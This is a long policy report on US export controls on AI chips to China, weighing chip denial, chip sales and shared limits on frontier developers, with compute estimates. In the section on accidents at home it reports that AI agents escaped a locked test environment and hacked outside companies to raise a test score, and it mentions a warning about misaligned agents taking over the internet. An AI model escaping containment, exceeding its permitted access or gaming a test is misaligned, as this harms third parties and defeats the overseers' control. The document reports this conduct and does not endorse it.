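The advantage extends to running models. Amodei describes future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and the number of geniuses depends on how many copies of the model the chips can run. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. If both countries had the same model, the United States could run about nine times as many copies to work as researchers, office workers or military planners.

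Denying rivals compute also limits what they can do with stolen models. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter predicted that China would steal the first very powerful models almost immediately. Another replied that China probably wouldn't have enough compute to compete using them. The reply is persuasive for uses that need millions of copies, such as running an economy, but much weaker for a cyberattack or weapons project that needs only a few.

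### What a lead would protect against

Pottinger told the House committee that Nvidia's H200 chips would help China with nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, drones and military command networks, among other things. Feith cited Israel's 2025 campaign, which killed or targeted dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on its first night, and Ukraine's drone attack on strategic aircraft, launched from deep inside Russia. He expects countries that master this kind of precise, intelligence-led warfare to have an enormous advantage, and fears that China will use the same technology to track and coerce individuals.

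In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks, so that the partners could fix their systems first. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

Amodei thinks even equality between the United States and China in AI would be dangerous, because China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. He says he does not want to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI. A year later, in a longer essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compared chip sales to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company had made the casings.

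In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and points out that factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. Amodei's answer is that AI will help build better AI, so the leader may pull further and further ahead. If that is wrong, a one-year lead in AI would give at most about a year's advantage in whatever AI contributes to warfare, and less if armed forces are slow to adopt it.

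### Buying time for safety

Amodei explained the safety argument most clearly in the ChinaTalk interview. If the United States is two years ahead, it can spend six months making its AI safe and still be 18 months ahead. If the two countries are level, any pause puts the more careful one behind. A country can also build a lead by accelerating, but that leaves less time for caution. Amodei prefers holding back the rival because it widens the gap without reducing that time. He also said the plan "may be futile".

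Anthropic adds that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also argues that it matters who first develops AI with dangerous abilities. According to its paper, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. US government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

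But export controls restrain only the country that is behind. They don't require American developers to slow down, and those developers could use a two-year lead to race one another. Amodei's military argument even gives them a reason to hurry. If AI that improves AI can make a temporary lead permanent, testing delays the effort to make it so. Feith defends "light-touch" regulation at home and does not propose using any of the lead for caution. Bauschard sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that the United States would control it.

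Amodei replies that a lead makes caution possible, though it does not guarantee it. Opponents of safety laws say China will jump ahead if America slows down, and he calls this argument "absolutely correct" as things stand. He argues that a large lead would remove this objection. Congress could then bind all American developers with one law, so that none would lose by being careful. Amodei proposed legislation for this purpose in 2026. He does not think any authority could bind the United States and China in the same way.

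Other supporters of safety rules say that caution would have very little effect on the race with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, estimates that current safety proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. The estimate covers modest requirements, not a six-month delay.

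The United States would find it difficult to delay that long with its current lead. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the lead to be "at least several months", so six months of caution could use up most of it. Anthropic thinks that stricter controls and a crackdown on copying American models could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. Even then, somebody would have to decide to use that time for safety. Amodei himself writes that there is so much money in AI that even the simplest restraints struggle to win political support. His reply shows that denying rivals compute could help with safety, but only alongside domestic rules that many other supporters of denial do not want.

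### Scarcity as a bargaining chip

Some supporters hope that a shortage of chips will eventually lead China to agree to limits on AI. Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should threaten to throttle China's supplies to get a deal that slows both countries. Amodei was more sceptical in 2025. He thought that agreements with China might make AI about 10% safer, unless researchers found overwhelming evidence of danger.

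Bargaining requires a government that can loosen its controls as well as tighten them, and security-minded supporters want to make loosening difficult. Senator Tim Scott said at the December hearing that if advanced chips are reaching China, that door must be locked and "the key must be thrown away", according to Mollman. If the controls were permanent, a president could not offer to loosen them in return for a safety agreement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, also from December 2026, describes a similar choice between making technology deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly.

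China can bargain too. According to Feith, the Trump administration shelved its extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries because Beijing threatened to retaliate.

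## The case for selling to rivals

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that a Chinese AI industry that runs on American hardware threatens the United States less than one that doesn't need it. Few want to sell China everything. They disagree about how good the chips should be and whether the US government should take a share of the money.

### Who makes the case

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and owns roughly 3% of it, has the most to gain from selling to rivals. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He didn't ask the senators to allow sales to China, and he said Nvidia would comply with whatever policy the government chose.

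Huang was blunter in remarks he prepared for a closed interview with two House committees two days earlier. He argued that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market to expand in. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huawei became the largest maker of 5G mobile network equipment when the United States had no big manufacturer. Washington then spent years persuading allies to keep Huawei out of their networks.

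David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has argued since 2025 that America wins the AI race if most of the world uses American chips and models. On this view, market share is the main measure of success. Sacks also co-founded Craft Ventures, a technology venture capital firm.

Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank funded by corporations, charitable foundations and individuals. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), he accepts that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use worse chips. But he thinks the controls will leave the United States with a stronger competitor in the long run.

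Many in Congress distrust Huang's advice because of his financial interest. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator John Kennedy, a Republican on the banking committee, doubted that Huang was an objective source. Huang's financial interest is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### How dependence is supposed to work

Much of the world's AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest a lot of code, and its engineers have to learn new tools.

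Suppose switching from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's would cost a Chinese cloud company $200 million once and then save it $20 million a year, because the government subsidises Huawei's chips. The switch would take ten years to pay for itself, so the company stays with Nvidia. If Washington bans Nvidia's sales to China, the company has to spend the $200 million anyway. If Washington lifts the ban a year later, Huawei's chips are still $20 million a year cheaper, so the company has no reason to switch back.

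This is a good argument for continuing to sell to customers who haven't switched yet, but a much weaker one for reopening sales after a ban. Castro says that Chinese companies that once preferred American chips increasingly design products for Chinese ones. He also points out that nobody can plan a billion-dollar business around a product that the next US administration might ban.

Dependence also gives the supplier's government leverage, because it can threaten to cut off supply. In April 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment that had broken US sanctions. ZTE stopped most of its operations within weeks. To get its suppliers back, it paid a $1 billion fine, replaced its board and accepted American compliance monitors. The ban worked because ZTE couldn't replace its American parts. But it also gave other Chinese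 companies a reason to look for different suppliers, so the United States would lose this leverage if it used it often.

Another argument is that sales to China pay for American research. This has become less convincing as Nvidia has grown, because the company evidently isn't short of research money. In May 2025 Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion, equal to more than a third of Nvidia's revenue in its previous financial year. By autumn 2026, Nvidia was reporting data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in a single quarter. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in that quarter and expected operating expenses of about $11 billion in the next, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

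The same money would matter much more to Huawei's smaller chip business. Sacks defended sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 partly because they would deprive Huawei of orders at home that would help it grow and compete abroad. Huang said in May 2026 that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting its technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*.

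Supporters of sales worry about those exports because a country that builds its data centres on Huawei's chips will probably also adopt Huawei's software and technical standards. If it uses American chips instead, the United States can attach conditions. For example, Nvidia can require foreign cloud companies to install software that helps detect smuggling, which neither Nvidia nor Washington could demand of Huawei's customers.

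### How much to sell, and on what terms

Under free sale, Chinese companies could order the same chips as American companies. Hardly anyone in Washington defends this. Huang comes closest. He supports export controls in general but says that selling China weaker chips would only drive buyers away, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*. His Senate statement suggests keeping America ahead by serving American customers first instead. As long as those customers want nearly every chip Nvidia can make, that might leave few of the best ones for China.

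A more popular proposal is to sell chips that are a generation behind. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology without selling them the best of it. This can only work if the chip is good enough that Chinese developers choose it over Huawei's, but far enough behind the newest American chips that it doesn't let China catch up.

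The Trump administration chose to let Chinese companies buy the H200. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) says the idea was to make them dependent on it, so that they wouldn't bother to develop good chips of their own. By the US government's measure, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20, which Trump had called obsolete. Bloomberg reported at the time that officials expected American customers to stay about 18 months ahead in the chips they could buy.

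That lead will change as both sides' chips improve. Nvidia was already shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by November 2026, so the H200 is now two generations old. The January 2026 rule set fixed performance limits. If Huawei's chips become better than the H200, officials will have to raise the limits or lose the customers. The policy could therefore require the United States to sell China better chips each time China's own chips improved.

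The government can also attach conditions to sales, such as taking a share of the revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from H20s and similar AMD chips sold in China. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, Trump raised the share to 25%, which the government collects as a tariff, so it is formally a tax on imports. His decision on the H200 drew accusations that he was endangering national security, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025).

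If an H200 is worth $30,000, the tariff is $7,500. The government would receive $150 million from 20,000 chips, a trivial sum in the federal budget. The tariff also works against the policy's main purpose, because Nvidia has to charge $37,500 to keep its $30,000, which makes Huawei's chips more attractive. Taking a share of revenue doesn't stop a buyer from misusing the chips, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales.

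### Why Beijing discouraged the purchases

China's government rejected the H20 before it had to decide about the H200. Soon after Washington agreed to license the H20 in summer 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and told companies not to buy the chip. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that November that large orders "never materialized", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had insulted Chinese leaders. Apart from any insult, he had told them that the sales were meant to make China dependent.

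The H200 did little better. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but none had received any chips by mid-May 2026. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Beijing then relaxed its position slightly. By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, and a few other companies expected similar shipments, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports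 that those chips were supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

If all ten companies had the maximum allowance, the 20,000 chips known to have arrived were 2% of the total allowed. Nvidia said that H200s for Chinese customers brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. It also took a $0.4 billion charge related to the H200 in the first half of its financial year, and said Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the chips it had licences for. Nvidia later stopped selling H200s under the licences, and in November it forecast no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres in the following quarter.

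One reason Brookings gives for Beijing's reluctance is that Chinese officials often protect a basic industry even when this hurts the companies that use its products. In the early 2000s they kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments until the local network, UnionPay, could compete, although merchants got worse service in the meantime. Mastercard didn't process its first domestic transaction in China until 2024. If Beijing treats chips the same way, it will accept weaker AI models for some years in return for a strong chip industry.

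Beijing also has good reason to doubt that the supply would last. Washington had already cut off the H20 once, after DeepSeek's success. A Chinese developer that built its business on the H200 might lose access as soon as it became a serious competitor.

Chinese developers also have alternatives. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Brookings calls the model close to the frontier. Chinese policy emphasises spreading useful AI through the economy more than having the best model, so being a few months behind may seem tolerable.

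### A customer that plans to leave

The most serious objection to selling is that China will use the chips to advance its AI while it builds an industry that can replace them. China made self-reliance in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the United States restricted AI chips. If its government intends to end its dependence regardless of US policy, sales give China computing power immediately in return for a little American influence that lasts only a few years.

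A cluster of 100,000 H200s running at 40% of its peak speed could perform 10^26 operations, the abandoned Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling a model, in about a month. The maximum allowance for all ten companies, a million H200s, would equal more than 400,000 of Nvidia's B300s in ordinary 16-bit calculations. By the estimate of Huawei's production that Feith cited, those million H200s would have roughly three to seven times as much computing power as Huawei's whole output in 2026.

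Huang's answers to this objection are hard to reconcile with his argument for sales. In May 2026 he said China already had all the chips it needed. If so, American chips would add little to Chinese AI, but Chinese companies wouldn't depend on them either. In 2025 he said the Chinese military would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time, but that risk should worry any Chinese company. When House members questioned him in December, Huang didn't repeat his earlier firm assurances that China wasn't using American chips to train its weapons, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*.

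A better reply is that private companies buy most of the chips, and many of them prefer Nvidia's even though the Chinese state wants self-reliance. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing and don't want to rely on it. The black market is also evidence of Chinese demand. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. The 20,000 licensed H200s would draw perhaps 30 megawatts with their servers and cooling, about a fiftieth as much. Supporters of licensing can fairly say that China is getting the chips anyway, and that officials would at least know who has them if the sales were legal.

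Beijing's move to block H200 chips also suggests that the dependence argument is partly right. Chinese officials would have little reason to block them if they thought their companies would switch to Huawei regardless. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom Brookings quotes, thinks that buying many H200s "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and make China dependent again on technology that Washington controls.

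But this also means the United States can't create the dependence by itself. Beijing can let in enough chips to ease a shortage and block further imports that would take customers from Huawei. It would then get much of the benefit of the trade and avoid most of the dependence. The small deliveries in August fit that approach, although two shipments are too few to establish a pattern.

The strength of the case for selling chips to China depends on how fast AI develops. If the decisive advances come before 2030, as Amodei expects, extra chips now could help China more than any later influence would help the United States. If progress takes decades, the United States could benefit much more from a lasting role in China's chip market than from a short delay in China's AI development. Brookings cites a similar point by the analyst Timothy B. Lee, who wrote that the Diffusion Rule seemed designed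 for a world in which transformative AI arrives within three to five years.

Brookings concludes that American companies have already lost the Chinese market and should focus on keeping their markets elsewhere. The case for selling is stronger outside China, because most governments have no prospect of making their own advanced chips and many would choose American ones if they could get them easily. When the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted remote access in November 2026, it said it was still committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". But the same rule tightened licensing for five more countries. Brookings had warned in June that controls on third countries would isolate American companies from the global market.

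## The case for limits that bind every developer

Denying chips to China and selling them there are both plans for keeping the United States ahead. A third group doubts that being ahead will keep anyone safe, because American developers could also build something they can't control. This group wants limits on every frontier developer, American or foreign. Many in it would keep export controls but use them to enforce those shared limits.

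### How one-sided denial could feed the race

The argument starts with how restrictions look to the country they target. Scholars of international relations use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the second responds in kind. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that AI could produce an intense security dilemma, because the first country to build AI far beyond human intelligence might be able to dominate the world. They warn that the United States could lose such a race, that the race could start a war, and that humanity could lose control of the AI no matter who wins.

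Rendall and colleagues write about racing in general, but their reasoning also applies to export controls. Chinese officials can't easily tell whether a control is meant to buy time for safety or to secure military superiority, especially since American supporters give both reasons. It is hard to know how much suspicion the controls add. China was pushing for self-reliance in chips before the controls, so they didn't start the rivalry, though they may have made an agreement harder to reach.

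A government that fears falling behind also has reason to hide what it has. AI is already harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and two countries that misjudge each other's strength might both expect to win a war. Chip controls probably make counting harder, because the owners of smuggled Nvidia chips in China have strong reason not to declare them. An agreement to limit compute would have to start from a reliable count.

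The race also gives politicians an excuse for weak rules at home. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to beat its rival. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, for example, warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it didn't become law.

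Abiri thinks dropping safeguards brings very little advantage. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so any lead it brings may soon disappear, while the dangerous abilities spread to everyone. Abiri adds that good rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, although much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation rather than AI.

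This is an argument against deregulation. A government could restrict China's access to chips and also regulate its own developers strictly. Amodei wants both, but Feith wants to deny China chips and keep American regulation light, so he fits Abiri's description well.

Finally, denying resources to rivals abroad does nothing to prevent accidents at home. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Restrictions on China could not have prevented this. In September, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

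### Four proposals

The proposals range from a treaty to a request for research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) designs a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. *Pacing the Frontier* is an open letter that employees of AI companies published in July 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for Congress to pass.

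| Proposal | Who would face limits | How much | Who would check | What an outsider would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's treaty | Frontier developers in member countries | Risk assessments, and perhaps later permits, for training runs above about 10^26 operations | An international AI agency | Large purchases of the best chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' pause button | Every developer | No training above a ceiling, possibly 10^25 operations at first | Auditors with a global chip registry and usage logs | Chips and the tools to make them |
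| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody yet | No figure | Systems that governments would first have to develop | Nothing specified |
| Amodei's law | Companies at or near the frontier | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Government agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside each company | No opt-out for American companies; China stays under export controls |

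Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's members may not export nuclear material to countries that fail to comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Members of the chip agreement would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to countries without certified safety rules. A country that refused to join would keep its old chips but fall behind as they went out of date. It could regain access to new chips by complying.

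The first step would be to give every advanced chip a unique identity and record each sale in a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it. Auditors could later send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that did not respond in time might be in use for an unreported training run.

The pause button is much stricter. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't settle on a ceiling, but they mention 10^25 operations, about half of what Belfield says OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A ceiling at that level would prevent anyone from training another model with as much computation as GPT-4. Regulators could enforce the ceiling through production quotas, export controls and chips that stop working when they reach a limit or lack a valid licence.

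The ceiling would also have to fall over time. If training became four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guessed in 2025, regulators would have to cut the ceiling to 2.5 × 10^24 operations after one year to keep permitted models from becoming more capable. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the ceiling, using tests of what models can do with less compute.

*Pacing the Frontier* asks for much less. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but doesn't call for a slowdown now. Its signatories explain that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). It had 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's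 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026).

Some state lawmakers wanted the companies to go further without waiting for Washington. In September 2026 they called for the companies to negotiate a pacing framework together that outsiders could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). Such a deal would run into the antitrust problems that a law avoids.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei published the legislative plan on 30 November. Under the plan, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could make the wait substantially longer. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build a better one.

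Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do. The government could block a release, or even a training run, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this "something close to a license to train" and the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

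Amodei previously considered capping the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. He now prefers to block models that reach certain capability levels without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer. His plan therefore covers American developers but doesn't directly limit their compute.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait. It has also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

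The waiting periods would probably gain much more time than the postponement. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week postponement would gain only two or three days, because Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime. All of these are middle estimates with wide uncertainty.

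People who want a full stop see Amodei's offer to slow down as close to nothing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and likens Amodei's offer to slowing to 85.

### Export controls as the enforcement arm

A treaty needs a way to penalise countries that refuse to join, and controls on chip exports already provide one. Belfield describes the American controls as the start of a non-proliferation regime. The United States can refuse licences, claims authority over most advanced chips made abroad, and has begun to count the compute that foreign data centres provide to Chinese companies. A treaty could use these controls and change only the conditions for getting a licence.

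That change matters for the complaint about hostility because it would give China a way to earn access to Nvidia's best chips. A Chinese developer can't get them now by proving that it tests its models carefully. Under Belfield's agreement, China could get them by adopting the safety rules and letting inspectors check compliance. Chinese leaders might still resent the pressure, but they would gain something by complying.

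This is why supporters of denial and supporters of treaties often back the same rules. Location tracking for chips, for example, helps the first group catch smugglers and the second find out where the world's compute is. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills as well as limits on American companies. Mowshowitz supports the bills too, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

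Successful negotiations would strain the alliance. Washington would have to loosen controls that Senator Scott wants to make permanent, and American companies would have to let inspectors into their data centres.

Export controls also don't apply to chips that stay in the United States, so a common limit needs domestic law as well. The existing rules are much stricter for Chinese companies using foreign data centres than for developers in the United States. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports about data-centre clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H200s. The November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence once a foreign data centre provides a Chinese company with 758 H200s.

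### Could anyone check?

The most practical objection is that nobody could verify a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 methods of monitoring and control and found that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. One is a meter inside each chip that counts its calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters and another 4 years to deploy them widely enough. Even if work had begun in April 2026, when the paper appeared, the meters would not be in wide enough use until late 2031 at the earliest. By then, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in a few friendly countries.

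Inspectors could start with cruder methods. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect, and cloud companies already keep records of who used which chips. Software has identified AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signs with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

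Ansari answers that chips don't need to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard for nuclear inspections. This is persuasive for limits on very large training runs, which need a lot of equipment. It helps less with Amodei's waiting period, because electricity meters can't show whether a new model is helping to design its successor. Checking that requires someone inside the company, and it is hard to imagine either government letting the other's evaluators into its leading developers.

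### Who would set the pace?

Others suspect that the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down. ABC News reported in November that the company was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

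That record is also a good argument for a law, since even a company whose chief executive wants to slow down evidently finds it hard to do so alone. Amodei's plan lacks some features one would expect an industry to ask for. States could pass stricter rules, and a company that obeyed the law could still face lawsuits for harm it caused. The limits would apply only at or near the frontier, so most newcomers would escape them. But the agency would have a lot of discretion over which models to block, and the companies it regulates would know more about those models than the agency would.

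Terry's claim in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that the proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" seems too strong. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, although Parekh notes that they specified no government role or means of enforcement.

### If China refuses

China might refuse to join, or might join and cheat. Rendall and colleagues reply that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States still has a chance to avoid provoking it. There has been a little cooperation. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would be a much smaller commitment than a limit on compute. Belfield expected an agency of American allies to be more likely at first than one that included China.

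Whether limits can work without China depends on how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. That lead could cover the two to five months of delay his waiting period might cause, but probably not the full year or two. This helps explain why he also wants tighter export controls, which Anthropic hopes could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months.

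Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will require a slowdown of many years, far longer than any lead the United States is likely to have, so China would have to take part. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, Lifland would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

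## Do the restrictions slow the targeted developers?

Chip controls slow a developer only if three things happen. The developer has to get fewer chips than it would otherwise have bought, the shortfall has to reduce its total compute, and the reduced compute has to produce weaker models or limit how many users it can serve. The evidence is strong for the first step and gets weaker for the later ones.

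### What Chinese companies can't buy

If the controls keep chips away from Chinese buyers, compute should cost more in China than elsewhere, and it does. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for compute than they would without the controls. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price in China of a rack of B300s, Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, surged to $2.8 million in early November 2026. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price of renting a B300 was down about 7% later that month. Purchase and rental prices can move separately, but a worldwide shortage would normally push both up.

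Legal purchases are small. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China in the 11 months after Trump allowed the sales. Chinese companies had earlier bought nearly $18 billion worth of the weaker H20s, which Epoch AI calculates had the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s.

Chinese chipmakers fill only part of the shortage. Tom's Hardware reports that they delivered 1.65 million AI chips and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%. But the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

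### How much compute China has

Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The most detailed public estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The middle figure that Feith gave the Senate, 660,000 H100-equivalents, comes from this paper, which also has enough information to work out a rough total for China.

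Epoch AI counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in publicly alleged cases of diversion, about a quarter of the roughly 1.2 million that China had bought legally or made itself. Including estimated smuggling beyond those cases, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents in the country at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million, with 8% or 9% in China. At Parrack's nine-to-one ratio, the United States would have about 17 million.

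An older count suggests a similar ratio. In March 2025, Epoch AI's list of known AI data centres included 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China, according to the website *US vs China*. The list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's large AI clusters, so it is weak evidence.

These totals exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which are the biggest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* noted in May 2026 that researchers knew reasonably well how much compute China made and bought, but not how much it used through cloud providers. ServerNews' *China gets round US sanctions through the cloud* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts rented compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October that rented chips could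 make up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If both forecasts were right, China's total would then be about 8.4 million H100-equivalents. Both came out before the November rule on remote access.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If that is right, the controls would have hurt Chinese developers much more with rentals covered from the start and little smuggling. China's experience up to November 2026 is therefore evidence about the effect of leaky controls.

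Rhodium Group counts rented chips as part of China's supply, so its estimate of the American advantage is lower than Parrack's. In its model, the advantage in 2027 would rise from 6 times to 12 times if the US strictly enforced restrictions against smuggling and remote access and ended H200 licences. If Trump instead let Chinese companies rent chips from big American cloud providers, the advantage would peak at 7 times in 2027, then fall to 5 or 3 times by 2030, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

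### The 1.5-gigawatt estimate

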